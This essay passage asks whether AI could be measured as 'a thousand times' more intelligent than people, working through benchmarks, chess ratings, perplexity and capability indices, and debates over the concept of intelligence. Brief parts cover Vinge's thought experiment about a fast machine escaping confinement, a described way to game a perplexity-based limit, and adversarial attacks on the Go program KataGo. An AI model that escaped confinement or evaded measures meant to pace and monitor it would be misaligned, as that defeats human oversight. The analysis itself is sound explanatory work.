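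No people took the new test. Many adults would probably fail on the chemical symbols but manage the reversed months, which the test rates as much harder. If their success did not fall steadily as the number of bits rose, the halfway point would be a poor summary of their ability. Their scores would also depend on who took part, since the puzzles are in English and draw mostly on Western culture. Nobody knows whether an ordinary adult would reach 50 bits or 300, so the scale cannot yet show how many times more intelligent than humans any model is.

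## Measuring intelligence by performance on tasks and prediction

AI developers usually measure a model by how many tasks it completes or how well it predicts text, and seldom in bits of difficulty. Dividing one score by another gives a ratio, and one measure has already given a ratio of more than a thousand, though between two models rather than between a model and a human.

### A score that stops at 100

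Scores on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, have risen very quickly. In July 2025, when the research group Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that scores on it no longer distinguished the best models from one another.

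Dividing one score by the other makes GPT-6 Astra about 20 times as good as the earlier model. No later model can do much better by this measure, since a perfect score is only 20 times the earlier model's 5 per cent. For one model to score a thousand times as much as another, the weaker one would have to solve no more than one problem in a thousand, and a 50-problem test can't register a score that low.

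Other ways of comparing the same two scores give larger factors. The best model's failure rate fell from 95 to 2.4 per cent, a factor of 40. The odds of a right answer rose from 1:19 to about 41:1, a factor of about 770. A score of 99.9 per cent, only about two more right answers in every hundred, would have raised that factor to about 19,000.

The ratio of scores also depends on which other problems are in the test. If Epoch had added an equal number of easy sums that every model gets right, the scores would have been 52.5 and 98.8 per cent, and GPT-6 Astra's score would have been only 1.9 times the other model's. These ratios all compare one model with another. A mathematician from the wrong field might solve none of the Tier 4 problems, and the ratio of the machine's score to hers would then be undefined, because hers would be zero.

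### A thousand to one at chess

Chess ratings have no maximum score. The usual formula for predicting a result from two Elo ratings is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

A and B are the two players' ratings, and E is the share of the points that the first player is expected to win, counting a draw as half a point. The 1,200-point rating lead in Ord's example gives an E of 1/(1 + 0.001), or about 0.999, which is odds of a thousand to one.

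"A thousand times as good at chess" therefore has a clear meaning. By this measure, a club player rated 1600 is a thousand times as good as a beginner who would be rated 400. A world champion rated 2800 is a million times as good as the beginner, but few people would conclude that the champion is a million times as intelligent.

Chess also shows how much extra speed improves results. In *How Computers Play Chess* (1991), David Levy and Monty Newborn estimated that each doubling of a chess computer's speed adds 50 to 70 rating points. A thousandfold increase in speed is about ten doublings, which would add 500 to 700 points. The faster machine would then be favored over the slower one by between 18 and 56 to one. To be favored by a thousand to one through speed alone, it would have to be roughly 145,000 to 17 million times as fast.

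Even this probably overstates the gain for modern programs, because extra speed helps less as play gets closer to perfect. The strongest programs now draw with each other so often that organisers start their games from positions that favour one side to get decisive results. In noughts and crosses, where a careful child never loses, a computer gains nothing from being a thousand times as fast.

### Tasks that take a person twelve hours

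METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures models by the length of task they can complete, counted in human working time. Skilled people first do the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Models then attempt the same tasks. Their success rate falls as the human time rises, roughly along this curve:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^a)

P is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and a controls how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which its chance of success is one half. If a is 1, a model with a horizon of one hour succeeds on 80 per cent of 15-minute tasks and 20 per cent of four-hour ones.

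No single test was both easy enough for GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent paragraph, and hard enough for the models of 2025. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR therefore combined three sets of tasks. One set has 66 small software steps that each take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. Another has problems on which most experts can make some progress in eight hours.

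The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes, GPT-5 reached 3 hours, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached 12 hours.

Twelve hours is 1,440 times 30 seconds. This is a true ratio because working time has a real zero, but it is very uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR could only place the model's horizon between 5 and 66 hours, and the ratio could be anywhere from 600 to nearly 8,000. The human times are also uncertain, because METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

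The ratio compares Claude Opus 4.6 with GPT-3.5, so comparing the model with people requires a human horizon. METR's human testers, scored in the same way, had a horizon of about an hour and a half, which would put Claude Opus 4.6 ahead by a factor of 8. But that horizon understates what people can do. The testers could fail by giving up or by running out of time after eight hours, whereas programmers regularly finish projects that take months.

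Suppose a future model had a horizon a thousand times as long as Claude Opus 4.6's. It would have an even chance of completing a project that takes one programmer 12,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work. That would be very useful, but a human programmer could finish the project too. METR's scale rates tasks by how long they take people, so it cannot measure a model's ability to do tasks that no person could ever finish.

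Longer tasks also aren't necessarily harder. Addressing a thousand envelopes takes all day but requires no more thought than addressing one. Even among similar tasks, the time people need may rise much faster than the difficulty. A pupil might need weeks with a textbook to produce a proof that a mathematics student writes down in ten minutes, but that doesn't obviously make the student a thousand times as able. If we count doublings instead of multiples, 30 seconds and 12 hours are about ten and a half steps apart.

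According to Lee, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was twice as long as that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which was two months older. If the horizon in hours measured the amount of intelligence, AI would, strangely, have gained as much in those two months as in all the decades before.

The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of task. METR's earlier tasks were self-contained and easy to check, unlike much real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often coding agents completed research tasks at the company without help. In October 2026 they succeeded on 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. That implies a horizon of roughly two or three hours, whereas METR had estimated 12 hours for an older model eight months earlier. Success rates ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to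 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

The gap is larger at a stricter standard of 80 per cent success. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts horizons based on benchmarks at 33 times the horizon on real work at OpenAI and 41 times the horizon at Google. The same models could therefore be given multipliers that differ by a factor of more than 30, depending on whose tasks we use.

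In November 2026, METR updated its test to include much longer tasks and some that require judgement. The new report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the new AI tests designed by models to be useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On those tasks, any multiplier comparing models' performance with people's would be below one.

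### Getting more from each experiment

TasteVal, which Jaffe and Sherburn published in October 2026, compares machines and people directly on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The person or model being tested designs the experiments and draws the conclusions. The same coding agent runs the experiments for everyone, so programming skill makes little difference. The score depends on how much computing the experiments use.

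Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, so if the best expert's experiments used 1,000 hours of computing, the model would need about 435 hours to get an equally good result.

This is one of the clearest ratios between a machine and people. The amount of computing has a true zero, the human comparison was set in advance as the best of 24 people, and the skill measured, choosing which experiment to do next, is one that people would readily call intelligent. The ratio resembles Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficiency, applied to one kind of work. But it covers only the computing spent on experiments in eight AI research problems, so a hospital couldn't use it to judge how much better the model is at diagnosis.

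"A thousand times" would have a precise meaning here too: the model would get from one hour of computing what the best expert gets from a thousand. Efficiency on the test has doubled about every three months since December 2025, and at that rate it would pass that level in a little over two years.

Less than a year of data is thin support for such a forecast, and the limit on any researcher's efficiency is a better reason to doubt it. Ashby pointed out that nobody can select better than chance without information. If the best expert finds the answer in 50 experiments that each use the same amount of computing, and at least one experiment is needed to tell the right theory from the wrong ones, no researcher, human or machine, can be more than 50 times as efficient as that expert. A thousandfold advantage is possible only on problems where the experts use at least a thousand times as much computing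 as necessary.

### Predicting the next token

OpenAI has proposed measuring models by how well they predict text before they are trained for particular tasks. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that this single score could serve as a shared measure of general intelligence.

Language models start with pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. To test a model, researchers show it text it has not seen and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. They average the logarithms of these probabilities and drop the minus sign to get the log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. A lower loss means better prediction.

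For example, suppose a model gave the right token a probability of one half the first time and one quarter the second. With natural logarithms, the losses are 0.69 and 1.39, and their average is 1.04. Reversing the logarithm gives a perplexity of e^1.04, or about 2.8. On average, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A model that always predicted the right token with certainty would have a log-perplexity of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

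Pachocki gave a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, and about 0.91 for GPT-4, which could usefully reason step by step. A later model, at about 0.76, began to settle open problems in mathematics, one after another. He expected more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, though he didn't know what they would be.

He did not state the base of the logarithms, which affects the perplexities. Researchers normally use natural logarithms for this kind of loss, which would mean the perplexity fell from 2.69 to 2.14, a factor of 1.26. With base 2, the factor would be 1.17. In either case, the model that settled open problems is far less than a thousand times better than GPT-3.5 by this measure.

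The table assumes natural logarithms and gives several ways to compare the two models.

| Comparison between 0.99 and 0.76 | Factor |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1.26 |
| Log-perplexity | 1.30 |
| Distance from the lowest possible loss, if that is 0.60 | 2.4 |
| Probability given to a typical passage of 30 tokens | about 1,000 |
| Probability given to a typical passage of 100 tokens | about 10 billion |

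The second row can also be read as a measure of compression, because a program that predicts text well can store it in less space by using short codes for the tokens it expects. The newer model could compress the test text to about three-quarters of the space that GPT-3.5 would need, whatever the base of the logarithms.

The numbers in the last two rows are large because small advantages multiply. The newer model gives each token about 1.26 times the probability that the older one does, so over 30 tokens, or about two lines of text, the ratio grows to about a thousand. Choosing a passage of that length would let someone call the newer model a thousand times as intelligent.

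Pachocki warned that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. Some of any text is unpredictable, such as a name that a programmer picked on a whim, so even a perfect predictor would have a loss above zero. We might therefore count only the avoidable loss, meaning the part above this floor. If the floor were 0.60, the avoidable loss would have fallen from 0.39 to 0.16, a factor of 2.4. If the floor were just below 0.76, the factor could be a thousand, but then the range of 0.68 to 0.70 that Pachocki expects would be impossible.

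He also expected smaller gains to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor. If he is right, even a sound ratio of losses can't measure how many times more intelligent one model is than another. Water at 100 °C is only 9 per cent hotter than water at 70 °C on the Kelvin scale, but only the hotter water boils. Similarly, log-perplexity fell by less than a quarter as models went from fluent chat to new mathematics.

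Pachocki treats the falling loss as the main source of the new abilities. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi accepts that abilities grew as loss fell but asks how much of the connection is causal, since nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time. The post also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which values of the loss. Until someone can make such predictions, we can infer little from a forecast of lower loss about what a model will be able to do.

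The number also depends on the text and on how the model divides it. The test text was a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. A model that knew less about code and more about history would therefore score worse. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one divides the file into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0, and the first looks better only because it uses more tokens.

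Microsoft avoided both problems when it reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 model. It used OpenAI's test text, with OpenAI's permission, and the same way of dividing text into tokens. For other companies, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested counting bits per byte, which doesn't depend on how the text is divided.

### A limit on superiority

Pachocki wanted AI companies to agree on common limits, based on log-perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until they could monitor their models well enough. On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing one. Altman and Brockman suggested using Pachocki's measure to define the limits.

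A limit of this kind doesn't need a multiplier, because a rule that no company may train a model below 0.70 requires only that everyone can tell whether a model is below 0.70. But Altman and Brockman described their limit as a distance from human ability, and Pachocki's figures are all for models. Nobody has shown where a person would fall on that scale, or that predicting OpenAI's code token by token would be a fair test of a person.

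Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support such a limit but show how a company could get around it. Someone could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give any Z in the test text a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite. If perplexity were used to measure intelligence, this very capable model would rank infinitely far below GPT-3.5. An inspector would notice this trick, but probably not every subtler version.

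Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool. His main objection was that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models practise tasks such as writing code and receive rewards for doing them well. A limit on loss alone could therefore push companies to rely more on that stage.

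He compared loss with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score based on many tests. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives his figures for four OpenAI models.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but does worse on the tests, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first. The choice of measure therefore affects which model counts as more intelligent, not only by how many times.

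Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their index scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

Pachocki had already conceded that reasoning step by step greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss. He defends log-perplexity as a measure because he thinks better pretraining is the main source of surprising new abilities, which existing tests may miss. Kaplan's figures don't refute that argument, but they show that log-perplexity can't be all anyone means by a model's intelligence.

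### An index with a movable zero

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from dozens of tests. Models from different years have seldom taken the same ones, because developers stop using a test once it becomes too easy. Epoch solves this much as Thurstone did when he put children of different ages on one scale, by using tests that link one group to the next. It assumes that a model's score on a test follows this curve:

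score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. When capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50 per cent. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores.

These calculations use only the difference between C and D. Adding 1,000 to every capability and every difficulty would predict the same scores, so the data cannot determine a zero. Multiplying them all by the same number would also leave the predictions unchanged, if a were divided by that number. Someone therefore has to set the zero and the unit by choosing two fixed points, as Celsius did with the freezing and boiling points of water.

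In the table Epoch AI published with its finding that progress had sped up, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150. Neither score has a range of uncertainty, so they appear to be the scale's fixed points. GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an earlier version of the index.

Judged by the ratio of their current Epoch scores, GPT-5 is 1.15 times as capable as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If Epoch had instead set Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 1 and GPT-5's at 1,000, GPT-5 would be a thousand times as capable by the same measure, and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o would score about −82. All three models' test results would be the same.

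Differences on the index are more informative. The score rose by about 10 points from GPT-3.5 to that version of GPT-4o, and by about 18 from there to o3. The gain was nearly twice as large in the second interval, even though Kaplan found almost no change in loss there. This comparison doesn't need a true zero, but it assumes that a point represents the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale, and whether that holds depends on the assumed curve.

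The scores are also uncertain. The range for GPT-3.5 runs from 104 to 122. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that Epoch has since changed its statistical method, partly to estimate this uncertainty better.

Rasch's method of getting a ratio from the odds works only if every question separates people equally sharply. Epoch's formula lets each test have its own value of a, so the same gap between two models can give very different ratios on different tests. To take two invented values, a lead of 20 points multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 7 when a = 0.1 and by about 1,100 when a = 0.35.

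How models rank can depend on the subject tested. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports an overall score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on the mathematics tests, but Fable 5.1 led on the software tests, 167 to 164.

The index contains no score for a person, but Epoch has compared some of the models with its own staff. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

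## Superiority without a multiplier

A surgeon is vastly better than a schoolboy at removing an appendix, and the difference matters to the patient even though nobody could say whether the surgeon is a hundred or a million times better. Similarly, the claim that machines will be vastly more intelligent than people could be true and important without a number. It would then depend entirely on what "more intelligent" means and which tasks it covers.

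### A faster mind and a better mind

In *Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge distinguished two ways a machine could surpass us. To illustrate the weaker one, he asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. A prisoner could spend ten years planning an escape while about five minutes passed for the masters. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would get out, so he thought it hopeless to try to confine a machine that fast. He still called this only "weak superhumanity", because the machine would think as we do, but faster.

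Strong superhumanity would be more than a faster human mind, though Vinge admitted that it was hard to say precisely what it would be. He gave the example of a dog's mind run at very high speed, which might live through a thousand years without reaching any human insight. In his view, many speculations about superintelligence assume the weak kind, but the strong kind is the better guide to what would happen.

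The example is convincing about dogs, but it doesn't show that anything could be to us as we are to dogs. People can write things down, check one another's work and follow any procedure spelled out for them. Perhaps only a faster mind with more memory could rank above one that can do all this.

Nick Bostrom later distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, even if it is no faster. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, illustrates these forms with a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

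Speed can be expressed as a ratio, and so can the number of members in a collective, but a collective's achievements may not grow in proportion to its size. The guide's example is looking up a fact on the internet, where ten people searching at once would be only a bit faster than one.

In the discussion below the guide, one reader estimated from four lists of significant advances that the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists probably rose by about as much, so if that rough estimate is right, thousands of times as many scientists made important discoveries at about the same rate. Other readers replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One of them had done a simple experiment on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, and found that each later experiment had to be far more complicated.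 Whatever the cause, a thousand times as many minds need not produce a thousand times the results.

Quality is closest to what most people mean by intelligence, but there is no obvious way to express it as a ratio. As the guide points out, a mind can improve in quality in different ways, and it isn't clear what multiplying its quality by ten would involve.

Bostrom thought each form of superintelligence could eventually create the others. For example, a fast mind with enough time to think might design a better one. The differences between the three forms may therefore matter less in the long run than at first, but quality would still have no unit of measurement.

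### From a mouse to Einstein

Chalmers (2010) was unusually open about the measurement problem in *The Singularity*. He called a machine AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ if it is at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. He acknowledged that these terms assume there is such a thing as intelligence and that we can compare it between systems. Both assumptions can be disputed, but he adopted them to keep the argument simple. He also assumed that increasing a machine's speed alone does not make it more intelligent.

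AI+ means that one mind is above another, so it requires only an ordinal scale. AI++ involves comparing two gaps, so it requires something like an interval scale, but not a zero. A multiplier requires a zero as well. Chalmers used a multiplier only in an illustration, where each generation of machines is twice as fast as the last and 10 per cent more intelligent. After 73 generations, the machines would be a thousand times as intelligent as the first ones. If the first generation takes two years and each later one takes half as long, they would get there in less than four years. But without a zero, "10 per cent more intelligent" has no meaning, just as "10 per cent hotter" has none in degrees Celsius.

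The gap between a person and a mouse is also hard to use as a unit, because a mouse scores zero on the tests we use to compare people.

Chalmers also tried to make the argument without a measure of intelligence. He said it required only some quantity, G, linked to a set of cognitive capacities. In a commentary published by IEET, a technology think tank, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained that Chalmers had not specified G, the capacities, or the link between them.

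The complaint is fair, but an argument about an intelligence explosion may not need much more. If machines keep building machines that are better at building machines, and their scientific ability improves along with that skill, the result will matter to everyone. We still could not infer from the argument how much more intelligent than people the machines had become.

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks we misjudge the gaps between minds because we look only at people. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), he wrote that we picture the village idiot and Einstein at opposite ends of the intelligence scale. He argued that they would be "nearly indistinguishable points" on a scale that includes all possible minds.

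His reason comes from evolution. Children get a mixture of their parents' genes, so a complicated organ that depends on many genes can evolve only if nearly everyone in the species has those genes. Einstein and the village idiot therefore have the same brain parts, with small differences in how well they work. If that is right, a steadily improving AI might seem stupid for years and then pass the whole human range very quickly.

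In 1967, an MIT chess program was playing in tournaments at the level of a weak club player, but no computer won a match against the world champion until 1997. AI improved much faster in mathematics. The first version of ChatGPT made mistakes in school arithmetic in late 2022, and four years later AI was proving famous conjectures. These dates suggest that the distance from an ordinary person to a genius depends on the subject, which Yudkowsky's scale doesn't specify. They don't measure that distance directly, because companies also spent far more on AI in those four years than anyone had spent on chess programs.

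His argument does undermine the common assumption that the best human is near the top of what is possible. Machines may be able to far surpass Einstein, and we can say so without knowing by how much.

### The case against a single order

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, rejected such a scale. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), he argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no meaning. He gave the example of a squirrel, which can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns. A person can't do that, but nobody concludes that squirrels are more intelligent than people. Kelly thought that minds, like species, differ in many ways and have no single ranking in which machines could overtake humans.

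*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* applies a similar criticism to AI. It argues that AI is likely to be "strange", meaning superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others. It draws on Susan Schneider's idea of "savant" systems, which surpass people in a few restricted applications without ever reaching human level in general.

Others object to using people as the standard of general intelligence. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), by Goldfeder, Wyder, the machine-learning pioneer Yann LeCun and colleagues, argues that humans are specialists who can't see their own blind spots. Evolution made us good at what our ancestors needed, such as walking over rough ground and recognising objects, and these abilities seem easy to us only because we have them.

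Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player in history. He is superb compared with other people but weak compared with programs that are not very difficult to write. They conclude that people in general are bad at chess and that we call Carlsen good because we judge him by human standards.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk answered LeCun on the social network X in December 2025. Goldfeder and colleagues report that Hassabis and Musk accused them of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which means acting well in every possible environment. Nobody claims that people can do that, but a brain can in principle learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Hassabis called brains "extremely general" in this sense.

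Goldfeder and colleagues reply that no person has unlimited time or memory. For example, a person who followed Deep Blue's chess program with pencil and paper, even at one minute per position, would take 380 years to do one second of the machine's work.

Both sides can be right, because one describes what people could do with unlimited resources and the other describes what they can do in a lifetime. If Hassabis is right, there may be no task beyond us in principle, and every advantage a machine has would come down to time, memory or data, which all have ratio scales. But the ratio would be different for every task, perhaps enormous for chess and below one for recognising a friend's face, so even then there would be no single multiplier.

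Goldfeder and colleagues would measure AI by how quickly it learns new skills. This too would give a ratio, but a separate one for each skill. The proposal covers only useful tasks, and the paper leaves open how to decide which ones are useful.

Part of the disagreement is about whether intelligence is one thing. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) calls the two positions realism and pluralism. Realists hold that intelligence is a single, universal capacity that people, animals and machines have to different degrees. Pluralists hold that there are many capacities, each tied to a particular kind of creature and its surroundings, and that no common standard applies to them all.

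Realists and pluralists interpret the desert ant's navigation differently. The ant finds its way home across featureless sand by tracking how far it has walked and in which directions, a method that would work badly in a forest full of obstacles and landmarks. Realists say that ants and people both solve the problem of planning a route, but in different ways. Pluralists answer that the ant isn't planning anything, so only an observer sees a shared problem.

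These positions affect whether "X is more intelligent than Y" makes sense. A realist accepts it, a pluralist calls it a category mistake, and someone in between says that X is more intelligent at a particular task. Yet realism alone doesn't justify a multiplier. Oldenburg and colleagues note that realists need not believe that all systems can be ranked in a single order, since different systems may make the best use of different resources.

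Pluralism has its own problem, which Oldenburg and colleagues also point out. If every way of thinking that suits its surroundings counts as intelligent, every surviving species is intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. Strict pluralism also seems wrong about easy cases. A pocket calculator is better than a person at long division, and we can say so even though the two work in completely different ways. The position in between, which compares minds one task at a time, is the most defensible.

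### Better at everything

Kelly's argument proves less than he thought. Size has three dimensions, but a wardrobe that is taller, wider and deeper than a chest is still bigger. Similarly, if one mind is better than another at every task, we can call it more intelligent without deciding how much each task counts. Economists and mathematicians call this relation dominance. It doesn't depend on weights, unlike the multiplier, which ranged from 0.5 to 5,000 for the same machine depending on the weights chosen. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine requires the machine to dominate every human by a wide margin.

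Dominance has the disadvantage that a single exception disproves it. If a machine had a 99 per cent chance of being ahead of people on each of 1,000 independent tasks, it would be ahead on all of them only about once in 23,000 times.

Dominance also depends on the list of tasks. A machine may beat people at "vision" as a whole but lose to them at counting overlapping shapes, so it may no longer be dominant once one task is divided into several. Majumdar (2026) similarly argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that a system's intelligence can be general only relative to a stated set of tasks, a way of scoring them and a limit on resources, and that claims without these details are undefined rather than false.

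Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, quoted in *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025), is less strict because it requires superiority only in "virtually all domains of interest". "Virtually" allows a few exceptions, but someone has to decide how many are too many and which domains are of interest.

AI in 2026 shows how far ahead a system can be without being dominant. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes six months of results in mathematics. In May, an OpenAI model settled a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. A month later, it released 706 significant results at once.

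On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Alpöge's proof has 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets computers check every step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, a day later, two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct.

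International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge directed the work toward a promising approach and that Claude then made technical advances beyond Alpöge's command of the subject. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard remarked that no human yet fully understands the proof. The proof is about the closest thing yet to an example of quality superintelligence, at least in one field.

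It still doesn't give us a ratio, because either someone has a proof or they don't. Mathematicians are also checking a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and shared with colleagues months earlier. If the draft is correct, a person can prove the theorem too, and the machine's advantage would have to be in how quickly it found a proof or how much else it can prove.

Four days after Alpöge's announcement, Google researchers published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of 544 questions that most people find easy. They collected silly AI mistakes of the kind people share on social media and wrote new questions like the ones that led to them. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another is what colour the third letter of each word on a neon sign is. The questions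 come in groups of four similar ones.

The five best of 18 models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. When they had to answer consistently across repeated tries and all variants of a question, their average fell to 86 per cent. Across all 18 models, 73 per cent of wrong answers involved visual perception, where longer reasoning helped much less than it did with text.

The stricter rule would lower anyone's score. Someone who is right 97 per cent of the time and makes mistakes at random will get four answers in a row right only 89 per cent of the time. People's mistakes on easy questions also aren't all random. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) describes an experiment in which people answered the same everyday questions twice. Getting a question wrong the first time raised the likelihood of getting it wrong again by a factor of 3.84. The 86 per cent alone therefore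 doesn't show that the models are less reliable than people.

The choice of questions also puts the models at a disadvantage. An original question qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Somebody could instead write a test from optical illusions and long multiplication, and people would do very badly on it.

But refuting dominance doesn't require a fair selection of tasks, because one task where people do better is enough. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) contains clearer cases. Its 85 visual puzzles include counting tangled loops or the separate regions in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1 per cent, while the best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6 per cent and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5 per cent. Dividing those scores would make people nine times as intelligent as GPT-5.5 and 27 times as intelligent as Fable 5. Newer models have since replaced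 both, and three people are a small sample, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance.

So neither people nor the AI systems of 2026 dominate the other, and whether either is more intelligent overall still depends on how much weight each task gets.

This may change, as Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that models made significant progress on the test in six months. The company has invited the public to send in everyday questions that models still get wrong. No list of successes can prove dominance, because the next question might be an exception. The best evidence for dominance would be that people searched for exceptions for a long time, with good rewards for finding one, and found none.

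### Power without dominance

Humans aren't better than other animals at everything. Clark's nutcracker, a bird of the crow family, remembers where it has hidden thousands of seeds, a task people would do poorly. But people decide whether the nutcracker's forest stays standing, because they can do a few things that matter much more, such as planning together and making tools. A machine could likewise gain great power over people while remaining worse than they are at many things.

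Pluralists can accept this argument as easily as realists can. Oldenburg and colleagues suggest that if "intelligence" is too vague to be useful, we can ask more specific questions, such as how dangerous a system is to others. Erler and Müller point out that even machines superintelligent only in particular domains could seriously disrupt society and threaten many occupations.

Yudkowsky compared Alpöge's announcement to a private company revealing that it had made a million tons of enriched uranium. Understanding AI takes that view seriously but offers another, that the ability to solve such problems may not extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and coding. Models might prove the hardest theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding. But it adds that the work of making AI more capable is more like mathematics than wedding planning.

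How much a weakness limits a machine depends partly on what happens when the machine fails. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in one attempt in a hundred. If a computer can check every attempt, 500 independent attempts give the model a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one correct proof, and the failures waste only computing time. But a model that books travel can't try 500 times. If it gets each step right 97 per cent of the time and nobody checks its work, it will finish a 50-step job without a mistake only 22 per cent of the time, which can make it useless as a travel agent.

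Weaknesses also matter more when an opponent is looking for them. In 2022, researchers trained a program solely to beat KataGo, which plays the board game Go far better than any human. The new program won nearly all its games against KataGo, but ordinary amateurs could easily beat the new program. Since KataGo beats those amateurs, the three can't be ranked from best to worst, even at a single game. The following year Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the attack and won 14 of 15 games against a top Go program. Developers then trained KataGo to resist the attack, but researchers found new attacks that worked.

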